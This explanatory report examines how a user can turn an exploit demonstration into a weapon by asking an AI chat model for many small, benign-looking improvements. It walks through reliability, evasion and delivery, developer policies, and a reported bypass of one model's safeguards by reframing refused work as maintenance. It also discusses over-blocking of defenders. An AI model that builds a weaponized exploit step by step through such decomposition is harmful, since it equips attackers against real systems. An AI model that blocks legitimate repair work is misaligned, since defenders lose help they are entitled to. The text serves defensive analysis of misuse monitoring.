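# Turning exploit demonstrations into weapons through many benign-looking AI requests

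## What separates an exploit demonstration from a weaponized exploit?

An exploit is code, or sometimes just an input, that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Security researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is real so that the software's maker will fix it. Criminals and governments write them to break into other people's computers. AI chat models can now help with both, and the companies that develop them try to allow security research while refusing to help with break-ins. This is difficult because a user can start with a demonstration that a model is willing to write, then ask for a series of modest improvements until the code is good enough for an attack. Recognizing when that has happened requires some idea of what makes code good enough, which security people were arguing about well before chat models could program.

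### Four terms and an invented flaw

Suppose a company sells a booking program to dental practices. Patients use a web page to choose a time and leave a note for the dentist. Because of a programming mistake, the program treats a note written in a certain odd way as an instruction to the computer and carries it out. This example is invented and leaves the mistake vague, but it is enough to define the terms.

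A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make software do what its owner did not intend. Official definitions are wider. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers weaknesses in an organisation's systems, procedures and controls. *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, includes any set of conditions that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. By that definition, a bad configuration or an unlucky interaction between two sound programs can be a vulnerability. Here the narrower sense, a flaw in software, is enough.

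The oddly written note is an exploit. Suppose the researcher who found the mistake writes a note that makes the computer open its calculator. She tries it on her own laptop, against one version of the booking program, and it works about one time in three. Her note is a proof of concept, or demonstration, which is an exploit that shows a vulnerability is real, usually under favourable conditions and with a harmless effect. She sends it to the company. According to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a page from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, researchers and vendors regularly exchange such code because it shows how an attack would work and helps the vendor develop a repair. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), a large study of published demonstrations, adds that they also help weed out false alarms and show how serious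 a flaw is.

A weaponized exploit is fit for use against real targets. For the booking program, that would mean a note that works at nearly every surgery, goes undetected by the surgery's security products, and comes with a way to reach surgeries.

A computer that opens a calculator on a stranger's command will usually obey other commands too, so the demonstration's harmless effect protects nobody once the code has left the researcher's hands. The surgeries are protected because the demonstration lacks the other things a weaponized exploit needs.

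The difference doesn't lie in who runs the code either. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, and its test for "active exploitation" is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Research on an exploit and proofs of concept do not count. This test suits a catalogue of attacks, but it doesn't help sort code, because a tester hired by the surgery and a thief can run exactly the same program, and nothing in the program shows which of them had permission.

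### Reliability, evasion and delivery

Here, "hardening" an exploit demonstration means adding the reliability, evasion and delivery it lacks. (Security staff more often use the word for making a system safer against attack.) Each of these properties makes the code more dangerous in its own way, and there are honest people who want each one.

Of the changes that turn a demonstration into a weapon, making it reliable looks the most innocent. FIRST, the non-profit body that maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), describes proof-of-concept code as code that does not work in all situations and that a skilled attacker may have to modify substantially. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* also lists the difficulty of reproducing published demonstrations as an obstacle to research on them. An attacker who downloads a demonstration therefore often still needs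 skill to make it work. Code that works consistently can compromise more machines, but the larger change may be in who can use it. FIRST notes that easy-to-use exploit code adds unskilled people to the pool of potential attackers.

There are also strong legitimate reasons to want a reliable exploit. A company that has repaired its booking program wants to know whether the repair holds. If the researcher's note works one time in three, the company learns very little from a single failed attempt, because an attempt on the unrepaired program would also fail two times out of three. It would take about ten failures in a row to bring the chance of an accidental pass below two percent, assuming that the attempts are independent. With a dependable exploit, one attempt is enough. Reliability also matters to testers who work on live systems, because unreliable exploits tend to crash things, and a crash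 during a security test could lose a dentist the week's appointments.

Evasion means getting past whatever would detect or block the attack, such as security products, network filters, or an employee who reads the logs. It mainly gives the attacker more time. An attack that sets off an alarm at the first surgery may be blocked at the second, because the security product's vendor can send a description of it to all its other customers.

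FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives some idea of how much detection helps a defender. In its worked example, a severe flaw reachable over the network scores 9.3 out of 10. A firewall in front of the system lowers the score to 8.7, and an intrusion prevention system (a filter that recognises and stops known attacks) lowers it further, to 7.7, if it has a validated signature for that flaw. FIRST does not say so, but an exploit that the filter fails to recognise cancels this second reduction, because the reduction depends on the filter recognising the attack.

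The people with a legitimate reason to want evasion are mostly professionals who test defences. An organisation that pays for detection may hire a team to attack it unannounced, to find out whether the attack is detected. The researcher with the calculator only needed to show that the booking program was broken. Evasion doesn't help show that, though it does test the surgery's alarms. Unlike a request for reliability, a request for evasion therefore makes sense only alongside a second project, an authorised exercise against somebody's defences.

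Delivery is how the exploit reaches its victims. How much of it an attacker needs depends on the flaw. Anyone on the internet can reach some vulnerabilities, so the attacker only has to find the vulnerable machines. Others require a person to do something, such as open a file, so the attacker has to trick someone into doing it. In the most extreme case, code spreads from machine to machine without any human action, a property CISA calls wormability. Delivery turns an attack on one computer into an attack on many without changing the exploit itself.

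Testers also want delivery, in a restricted form. A company may want to know whether its mail filter stops a dangerous attachment, or whether its staff open it. A chain of four hundred surgeries may want to check all its computers without sending someone to each site. Both tests are limited to a list of machines whose owner has agreed, but the code can look much like code used against machines without consent.

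The harm an exploit can do is roughly proportional to the number of machines it reaches, multiplied by the share on which it works, multiplied by how long it goes unnoticed. If any of these is close to zero, the total stays small. A fully reliable exploit that sets off every alarm and that nobody can deliver is useful for testing but can do little harm. This is a problem for anyone judging requests one at a time, because the last property added may account for most of the increase in danger even though the request for it is no bigger than the ones before.

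The work needed to turn a demonstration into a weapon also varies widely between flaws. FIRST's highest grade of maturity includes flaws that a person can trigger by hand, without exploit code, and whose details are widely available. For these, there is hardly any reliability left to add. Others may take weeks of expert work, and a model's help matters most for those.

### How FIRST grades maturity

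Security staff have reason to grade exploits because they have more flaws than they have time to repair. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each vulnerability a severity score from 0 to 10, based partly on the state of exploitation. FIRST has defined that part of the score in two quite different ways, named Exploit Code Maturity in version 3.1 (FIRST, 2019) and Exploit Maturity in version 4.0 (FIRST, 2023).

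| Version | Level | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Unproven | Nobody has made exploit code available, or the exploit exists only in theory |
| 3.1 | Proof-of-Concept | Code exists but fails in some situations; a skilled attacker may have to rework it |
| 3.1 | Functional | The code works in most situations where the flaw is present |
| 3.1 | High | The code works in every situation, or a worm or similar program is delivering it, or the attack needs no code and the details are widely available |
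| 4.0 | Unreported | The analyst knows of no public demonstration, no reported attack and no public toolkit |
| 4.0 | Proof-of-Concept (POC) | A demonstration is public, but the analyst knows of no reported attack and no public toolkit |
| 4.0 | Attacked | Someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or a toolkit that simplifies attacks is available, publicly or privately |

The older scale mostly rates the code. Its levels depend on whether the exploit works at all, in most places, or everywhere, and the top level also covers delivery, in the form of a worm. The newer scale rates what people know about the exploit's existence and use. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, a list of the changes, records that FIRST also dropped the word "Code" from the scale's name.

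Two cases show the difference. Suppose an attacker has a flawless exploit for the booking program but has never used it or told anyone about it. The way it works would place it near the top of the version 3.1 scale, although no outside analyst could know to put it there. Under version 4.0 the correct rating is Unreported, because the definition refers only to what the analyst knows. Now suppose someone uses the researcher's unreliable note to attack a surgery and fails, and the surgery reports the attempt. The code has not improved, so version 3.1 would leave it at Proof-of-Concept. Version 4.0 would move the vulnerability to Attacked, because it counts failed attempts.

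The two versions overlap somewhat. In both, FIRST introduces the measure as an estimate of how likely an attack on the vulnerability is, and the top level of version 3.1 partly reflects what is happening in the world as well as the quality of the code. But a hospital deciding which vulnerabilities to repair can look up reports of attacks much more easily than it can test an exploit, so the newer scale is probably better for it.

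Other public scales take the same approach. CISA's guide to deciding which flaws to repair first sorts vulnerabilities by whether there is no evidence of exploitation, a public proof of concept or active exploitation. The guide states that this does not measure how easily an adversary could develop exploit code. CERT/CC publishes a parallel scale that classifies typical code from Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made exploits, as "Public PoC", while FIRST's version 4.0 treats the availability of exploit toolkits as grounds for "Attacked". The same software can therefore count as a mere demonstration under CERT/CC's rules and as the top level of maturity under FIRST's.

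The version 3.1 scale, though superseded, is more useful than version 4.0 for deciding what a chat model should write. When a model improves an exploit in a conversation, the code changes, but no attack is reported and no public toolkit appears, at least until somebody uses or publishes the result. The version 4.0 rating therefore stays the same, while the version 3.1 scale can record the code's change from Proof-of-Concept to Functional.

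Even that scale has no step for evasion. A separate measure in version 4.0 covers whether an attacker must get around protections built into the vulnerable system, but it describes the flaw and how hard it is to exploit, and doesn't cover whether a particular exploit avoids detection. Anyone who wants to grade all three kinds of hardening will have to add a step for evasion.

The numbers attached to the levels were not meant to measure what the code can do. Version 3.1 multiplies the severity score by 0.91 for Unproven, 0.94 for Proof-of-Concept, 0.97 for Functional and 1 for High, then rounds up to one decimal place. A flaw with a base score of 9.0 and no other adjustments therefore scores 8.2, 8.5, 8.8 or 9.0. Moving from a demonstration to working code adds only 0.3 points, but this doesn't mean that hardening hardly matters. FIRST was scoring the flaw, on pessimistic assumptions, and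 chose the weights so that the results would agree with a panel's ranking of vulnerabilities.

FIRST deliberately scores vulnerabilities pessimistically. Its guide explains that, unless the user of a score supplies other information, the calculation assumes an attacker already has a working exploit, although only three to five percent of catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) followed 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found a similar share, with public exploits for 3,164 of them, or about four percent. Where an exploit did appear, the median time to publication was two days and the mean was 91, so most came quickly and a few came very late. These counts exclude exploits that people kept private, and the 2020 study predates chat models that could write exploits. They do suggest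 that for most flaws nobody had bothered, or managed, to publish even the first piece of code. We can't tell from the counts how much of this was due to the effort required, which a model can now easily supply, and how much was because most flaws weren't worth attacking.

### What a chat model receives, and how it comes to refuse

Because a chat model keeps no running memory of a conversation, the service gives it one long text each time the user sends a message. This text contains the developer's standing instructions, the earlier messages and answers, and the new message. The model writes its reply by continuing that text piece by piece. Code from its second answer is therefore normally still there when it writes its ninth, unless the conversation has grown so long that the service has cut or condensed the early part. In a new conversation, the model has only what the user pastes in from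 the old one and, on some services, notes carried over automatically.

Developers rely on two main safeguards against harmful requests. One is refusal training. After a model has learned to produce text, the developer trains it further on sample requests, rewarding it for declining the harmful ones and answering the rest. This gives the model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, not a list of forbidden topics to check, so it may still answer a harmful request that differs enough from the training samples.

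The other safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers and can block them. It typically gives each text a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which blocking begins. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate, which is the share of harmful cases flagged, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases flagged. This tradeoff is especially difficult for exploits because the work is dual use, or useful to both attackers and defenders, and the harmless cases include requests from people repairing hospital software.

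Both safeguards can use the whole conversation or very little of it. A per-message check uses only the latest request. A decomposition attack takes advantage of this check's weaknesses by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable.

A user may split a task into separate questions, ask them in any order, perhaps in different conversations or of different companies' models, and combine the answers themselves. In that case, no model sees the finished product. But when a user hardens an exploit within one conversation, each new version of the program contains the previous ones, and the complete weapon may be in the transcript by the end. That should make it easier to detect for any monitor that evaluates the program as a whole.

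The user also need not have a plan, though the word "attack" suggests one. A user may start out curious about a flaw, see that the work is going well, and only later think of a use for the result. From the messages alone, it would be hard to tell this user from one who had planned the whole sequence.

In the dentists example, a chat model with ordinary refusal training would very probably decline an outright request for a program to break into surgeries across the country unnoticed. But it might agree to write a harmless demonstration of the flaw in the booking program, to run on the user's own laptop. The user could then ask about making the code dependable, about security products, and about running it on more than one machine, with questions about error messages and tidier code in between. Each request builds on the last answer and goes a little further, and a tester somewhere would have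 a good reason to send it. By the end, the user has the program that the model would have refused to write at the beginning.

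## Do AI developers' rules allow a bare demonstration?

In the dentists example, the chat model agreed to write a harmless note that opens a calculator. It probably should have declined under the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI apply to their most capable models in 2026. Both companies try to stop those models from writing exploits for ordinary users, and OpenAI has said that this includes demonstrations. The companies' general terms of use are much vaguer, as are Google's, and none of these documents mentions a series of requests that is more harmful together than any one request is alone.

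### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic has published the most detailed rules of the three developers. They describe which requests the classifiers should block for Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in June 2026. In a post on these safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories.

Prohibited use is work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, stealing data or sabotaging a power station. The classifiers should block all of it. High-risk dual use is work that security professionals do every day but imitates an attack, such as testing whether a company's network can be broken into or developing an exploit. Anthropic says a legitimate request of this kind differs from a harmful one in who is doing the work and with what authority. It can't yet check that well enough, so it expects to block these requests too.

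Low-risk dual use, which leans towards defence, includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. Benign use includes writing secure code, fixing simple or already identified flaws, debugging, studying how malware works, and teaching. If the classifiers block any of these benign uses, Anthropic regards it as a false alarm.

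Applied to the dentists example, the lists give roughly this result:

| Request | Category | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the known mistake in the booking program | Benign | Allow |
| Find the mistake in the first place | Low-risk if other widely available models can find it, otherwise high-risk | Allow in many cases if low-risk, block if high-risk |
| Write the note that opens a calculator | High-risk (exploit development) | Block |
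| Make the note work at nearly every surgery | High-risk (exploit development and weaponization) | Block |
| Get the note past security products | Prohibited (defence evasion) | Block |
| Spread malicious code to surgeries | Prohibited (malware delivery) | Block |

Anthropic's list has a single entry for "exploit development and weaponization", so a demonstration that works one time in three falls in the same category as an exploit that works every time. A request moves to a different category only when the user asks for evasion or delivery. This matters little now, because the classifiers should block both categories. It will matter more if Anthropic opens the high-risk category to verified professionals, which it says it hopes to do once it has better controls. They could then get help making an exploit reliable but not with evasion, even though Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly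 use evasion in their work.

Applying the lists also requires knowing what a piece of code is for, because debugging is benign unless the code is malware. If a user reports that a program fails on a second computer and asks for a repair, the right category depends on what the program does, which the latest message may not describe. Anthropic's post doesn't specify how much of the earlier conversation the classifiers consider. It mentions offline monitoring as a separate layer of protection, but the categories are lists of single activities.

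Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, and calls this a safety margin. The low blocking threshold catches the occasional dangerous request that looks mild, but also many requests from people repairing their own code. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, and expected the false alarms to frustrate users. With the larger margin, someone who tricks the classifier a little usually gets only an answer to a request inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous.

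### What OpenAI and Google have written down

OpenAI's general rules are less specific and do not mention exploits or demonstrations. The current text of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which takes effect on 20 November, forbids customers to use the company's services to destroy, break into or otherwise compromise systems or property that belong to someone else. The ban covers malicious hacking, and customers may not get round OpenAI's safeguards either. A user who runs the calculator note on her own laptop has compromised nobody else's system, even if the note works every time. Like CISA's test for active exploitation, the rule mostly concerns what somebody does with the code.

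Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to generate or distribute material that "facilitates" malware or the abuse of other people's services. Read broadly, this could include a demonstration, since an attacker might build on it. But Google allows exceptions for educational and scientific purposes, and wherever substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. A security researcher could reasonably claim either. The policy doesn't mention exploits, so she would have to guess how Google would treat her request.

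OpenAI's rules about access are its more informative ones. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that a request to find flaws in code could come from someone who plans to fix them or someone who plans to break in. It began offering fewer restrictions to users who had established their identity and purpose. These users still may not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorised tests, but the list of prohibited uses doesn't include exploit development.

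*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers of access OpenAI had by August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models without the outer filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models specially trained for security work, including exploit development. OpenAI tested both tiers on a set of advanced requests, including some for chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5 percent of them with default access and 2.0 percent with Blue access. The gain was small because the model was still trained to refuse such requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Red users, completed 95.0 percent. These results come from OpenAI's own test and are weak evidence about milder requests, like the one for a calculator note. They do show that for exploit work, who the user is can matter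 far more than how she words the request.

OpenAI took a clearer position on demonstrations when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. Campus Technology, in *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), reported that the broadly available version will review code for security and write fixes, but will refuse to create proof-of-concept exploits.

None of the three companies' rules mentions a series of acceptable requests. Google comes closest in its help page on enforcement, also called *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which warns that repeated violations may lead to account restrictions. But a user whose requests are all acceptable has committed no violations. OpenAI's newest model can take a user's record into account to some extent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from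 users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The same document describes tests with conversations in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intent. Those conversations concern self-harm and violence, though, so the results don't show how the model would handle an exploit that improves a little with each request.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release on 9 June 2026, because of a report that someone had got past the model's rules on exploits. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model launched the same day, had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Before the launch, Anthropic, government testers and outside firms had spent thousands of hours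 trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then did so by taking work the model had refused and presenting it as a routine maintenance task. According to Anthropic, the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and supplied code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon took its report to the government on the evening of Thursday 11 June. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls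 shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, a secondary summary, cites David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, as saying that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

The formal directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

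On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour Amazon reported. The company claims the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, in Tom's Hardware, described this single filter as the fix that ended the standoff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, reviewed the safeguards before the department lifted its controls. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

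The 99 percent figure is the catch rate for one known technique, not for all dangerous requests. Anthropic also admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. Far more people ask Fable 5 for help with ordinary code than imitate Amazon's researchers, so even a small rise in the false-positive rate could mean that most of the additional blocks affect people with harmless requests.

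When the classifiers block a request, the service passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 4.8 could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse, but the new classifier still does more to stop Fable 5 from handling such a task than to prevent the user from getting the demonstration.

### Was the output dangerous?

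Anthropic first responded, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After more testing, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight other models it named, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work.

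Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, agreed and went further. Anthropic had shown her the Amazon paper privately, and she wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read it. She reports that the researchers used open-source programs with known flaws and new code in which they had deliberately planted flaws, and that they needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into scripts that test repairs. In her view, the researchers had bypassed nothing, because they had asked the model to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes, which defenders need every day. She argued that no developer could remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Fortune (2026) reported her view that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighs the risk of attackers using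 the technique.

Anthropic describes one output as code that demonstrates an exploit, and Moussouris describes scripts that test repairs. These may well be the same thing. The dentists' software company needs a working attack to check its repair, so the calculator note both demonstrates the flaw and tests the repair. A developer therefore can't allow every request connected with fixing code and also block every demonstration.

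In June, Anthropic placed the behaviour that Amazon had reported in its safety margin, among tasks that it blocks only out of caution. In fuller lists published later, it put exploit development in the high-risk category and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Under those lists, the one demonstration looks like something the classifiers should have blocked for its own sake. Anthropic could reasonably answer that testing for a known flaw is part of repairing it, but the category would then depend on the code's purpose, which a classifier has trouble detecting.

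The government was worried about what else the technique might get the model to do. According to CyberScoop, it reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not exceed the bar set by Mythos. On this view, Haiku 4.5's ability to write the same demonstration proves little, because Haiku 4.5 has no stronger abilities that another bypass could unlock. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

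That argument would be strong if Amazon's technique had opened the way to the stronger abilities. Experts who spoke against the order told CyberScoop that the research had not shown anyone reaching those abilities, and Anthropic says none of its testers had found a method that unlocks the model broadly. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts wanted the government to withdraw the order, though most of them can't have read the paper. According to The Executive Brief, Semafor cited unnamed sources who said the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the technique. It was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion.

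On the public evidence, the output was ordinary. The best support for this is Anthropic's comparison with other models, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. But Amazon and the government both had the report, and the comparison was specific enough for either to repeat. A list of weaker models that can write the same code doesn't settle whether it was reasonable to suspend the model while checking for something worse.

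Moussouris was no happier after the controls came off. In July Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to rate the severity of the Amazon finding. Anthropic defines a jailbreak as an unusual way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. It has begun drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate jailbreaks that involve cybersecurity. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

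Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Reviewers may raise the provisional level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

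The third axis has a name that can mislead readers used to exploits, because a jailbreak can be very easy to "weaponize" while the code it yields is far from a weaponized exploit. Anthropic explains that the axis concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that works at the first attempt scores high, and one that needs many retries and expert prompting scores low. The resulting exploit may still work only one time in three. That kind of unreliability affects the capability gain score instead, which Anthropic lowers when an expert has to sort the useful outputs from the useless ones.

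Capability gain matters most, because a finding that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, the capability gain would have been considerable, assuming no other tool could find it. Finding it today provides no gain, because every scanner detects it. The Amazon finding would probably also score zero if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. That result would favor Anthropic, which wrote the draft, though Amazon is also helping to develop the scale.

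Comparing a new jailbreak's output with what existing tools can produce makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond. It is less useful for measuring danger, because an exploit does the same damage whether one model or ten can write it. As models improve, the baseline rises, and outputs that would once have alarmed people no longer count as dangerous.

The scale also fits gradual hardening poorly. A user who sends a series of individually acceptable requests may not be prompting the model in any unusual way, so it isn't clear that the result is a jailbreak. The draft lets reviewers raise the level when several jailbreaks are worse in combination, but it has no similar provision for combinations of acceptable requests.

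### How scarce is the skill?

A developer that lets a model write exploit demonstrations is relying on the difficulty of turning them into weapons. If few people can do that work, a demonstration is fairly safe to provide. But if a model can do most of it, a rule that allows demonstrations and forbids weapons protects people only as long as that model, and every other model the user can reach, keep refusing the later steps.

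Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described criminals who had an exploit for a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in a popular system administration tool. Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to find and weaponize the flaw, though it does not believe they used its own model, Gemini. This was the first time Google had identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The criminals planned to attack many targets at once, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented this.

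That confidence rests on the style of the code, which was full of textbook-like explanations and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote much of the code, but weaker evidence about how much the criminals needed the help, because an expert can also use a model to save typing. The exploit let an attacker skip the second step of a login, but only if the attacker already had a valid username and password. The flaw was an error of logic, where the vulnerable program trusted something it shouldn't have. An exploit for such a flaw tends to work every time once somebody has understood the error, so there may have been little left to do to make it reliable.

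The same report has more direct evidence on hardening. Google observed a North Korean group sending a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether demonstrations of them worked. Google's analysts judged that it would have been impractical for the group to manage so many exploits without AI. They also saw attackers using AI agents with deliberately vulnerable test systems, which suggested to them that the attackers wanted to make exploits more reliable before using them. Turning someone else's unreliable demonstration into a dependable tool used to require skill and a lot of tedious work, and these groups seem to be using models for at least the tedious work.

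Developers' own tests also support this. OpenAI uses ExploitGym to test whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit in a controlled environment, and ExploitBench to test whether it can develop a flaw in the browser engine V8 into a full exploit. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym and 100 percent on ExploitBench. The higher score on ExploitBench is odd, because OpenAI described it in August as the harder task, with more protections switched on and less information for the model. Perhaps the two tests award credit differently, or Astra is unusually good with browser engines. Either way, the gap between the scores means that its ability to finish an exploit must vary a great deal with the software.

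OpenAI has also tried its models on real programs, and reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could use together to escape one of the engine's protective barriers. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the finding, and Google issued a fix. An executive at SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said the model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed at over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. His remark appears in OpenAI's announcement, so it deserves some caution, but the V8 finding is on the public record.

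All this evidence is mainly about getting an exploit to work, and much less about evasion and delivery. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI wrote that its hacking contests for models miss the abilities that turn single exploits into "scalable, resilient cyber operations". Its most realistic test at that time, a simulated network, had no defenders who might notice an intruder and interfere. In a test of consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited flaws in real web applications in 90 percent of attempts, but OpenAI's own experts considered those flaws relatively straightforward. Google does report that several groups have used AI to help hide their malware, though it describes much of this work as experimental.

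Seven months later OpenAI made a stronger claim about Astra. It said that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without a human directing each step. If that is right, anyone with unrestricted use of such a model now needs mostly computing time to turn a demonstration into a working exploit. The general public doesn't have unrestricted use. The scarcity of skilled people used to provide protection, but with these models protection depends on how well the developer controls access and on whether the model can detect what it is helping to build.

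## Why does judging each message alone miss the build-up?

A request to improve a program describes a change, but the danger of the result also depends on what the program could already do. In the earlier example, a user asks for a repair because a program fails on a second computer. The request can be worded identically whether the program prints appointment cards or is the note that breaks into the dentists' booking system. The repair would let the card program print in more places, but it would let the note break into more surgeries.

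A per-message check judges the change a user requests. Another approach is to judge the code as it will stand after that change. The two usually agree when a user asks for a weapon outright, because the change is then the whole weapon. They disagree when a user builds the weapon through small changes that each look benign.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose every piece of code had a hazard score. The scores below are invented, and nobody can measure hazard this neatly. A harmless demonstration starts at 1, and the user then sends eight requests that each add 1.

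One developer uses a per-message check that refuses any request adding 3 or more. Another uses a cumulative line, which lets a series of requests bring the code to a total of 5 but no higher.

| Request | Hazard the request would add | Code afterwards, with the per-message check | Code afterwards, with the cumulative line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
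| 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 (refused) |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 (refused) |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 5 (refused) |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 5 (refused) |

The per-message check correctly passes all eight requests by its own standard, since each adds only 1, but the code ends at 9. Making the check stricter doesn't help much. A check that refuses additions of 2 or more still passes everything here, and one that refuses additions of 1 stops the user at the first small repair. In general, if a check allows each request to add up to *a*, then *n* requests can add up to *n* × *a*. The user can always send more requests, so the check limits how fast the hazard grows but doesn't cap the total.

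Simple addition also understates the per-message check's problem, because it assumes that each change adds the same amount of harm whatever the code looked like before. Harm grows with reach as well as reliability, so the same change can add very different amounts. Suppose a change makes the dental exploit work every time instead of one time in three. On the researcher's own laptop, this adds two thirds of a successful break-in per attempt. Across a chain of four hundred surgeries, it adds about 267 break-ins. A check that reads only the request can't distinguish these cases, so it can't work out how much harm the change adds, let alone the total.

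The cumulative line also has a weakness, because it works only if the check sees the whole program. Suppose the code has reached 5, and the user opens a new conversation and pastes in one fragment that does very little by itself. The check scores the fragment at 1, adds 1 for the requested change, and gets 2. The model makes the change, the user puts the fragment back, and the full program is now at 6. The check applied its rule correctly, but it saw only the fragment. Something similar can happen without any trick when a conversation grows so long that the service cuts the early part.

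Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, put the underlying problem formally. Call the harmful aim *h* and the requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ. In a decomposition attack,

*q*₁ ∪ *q*₂ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, while *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every single *i*.

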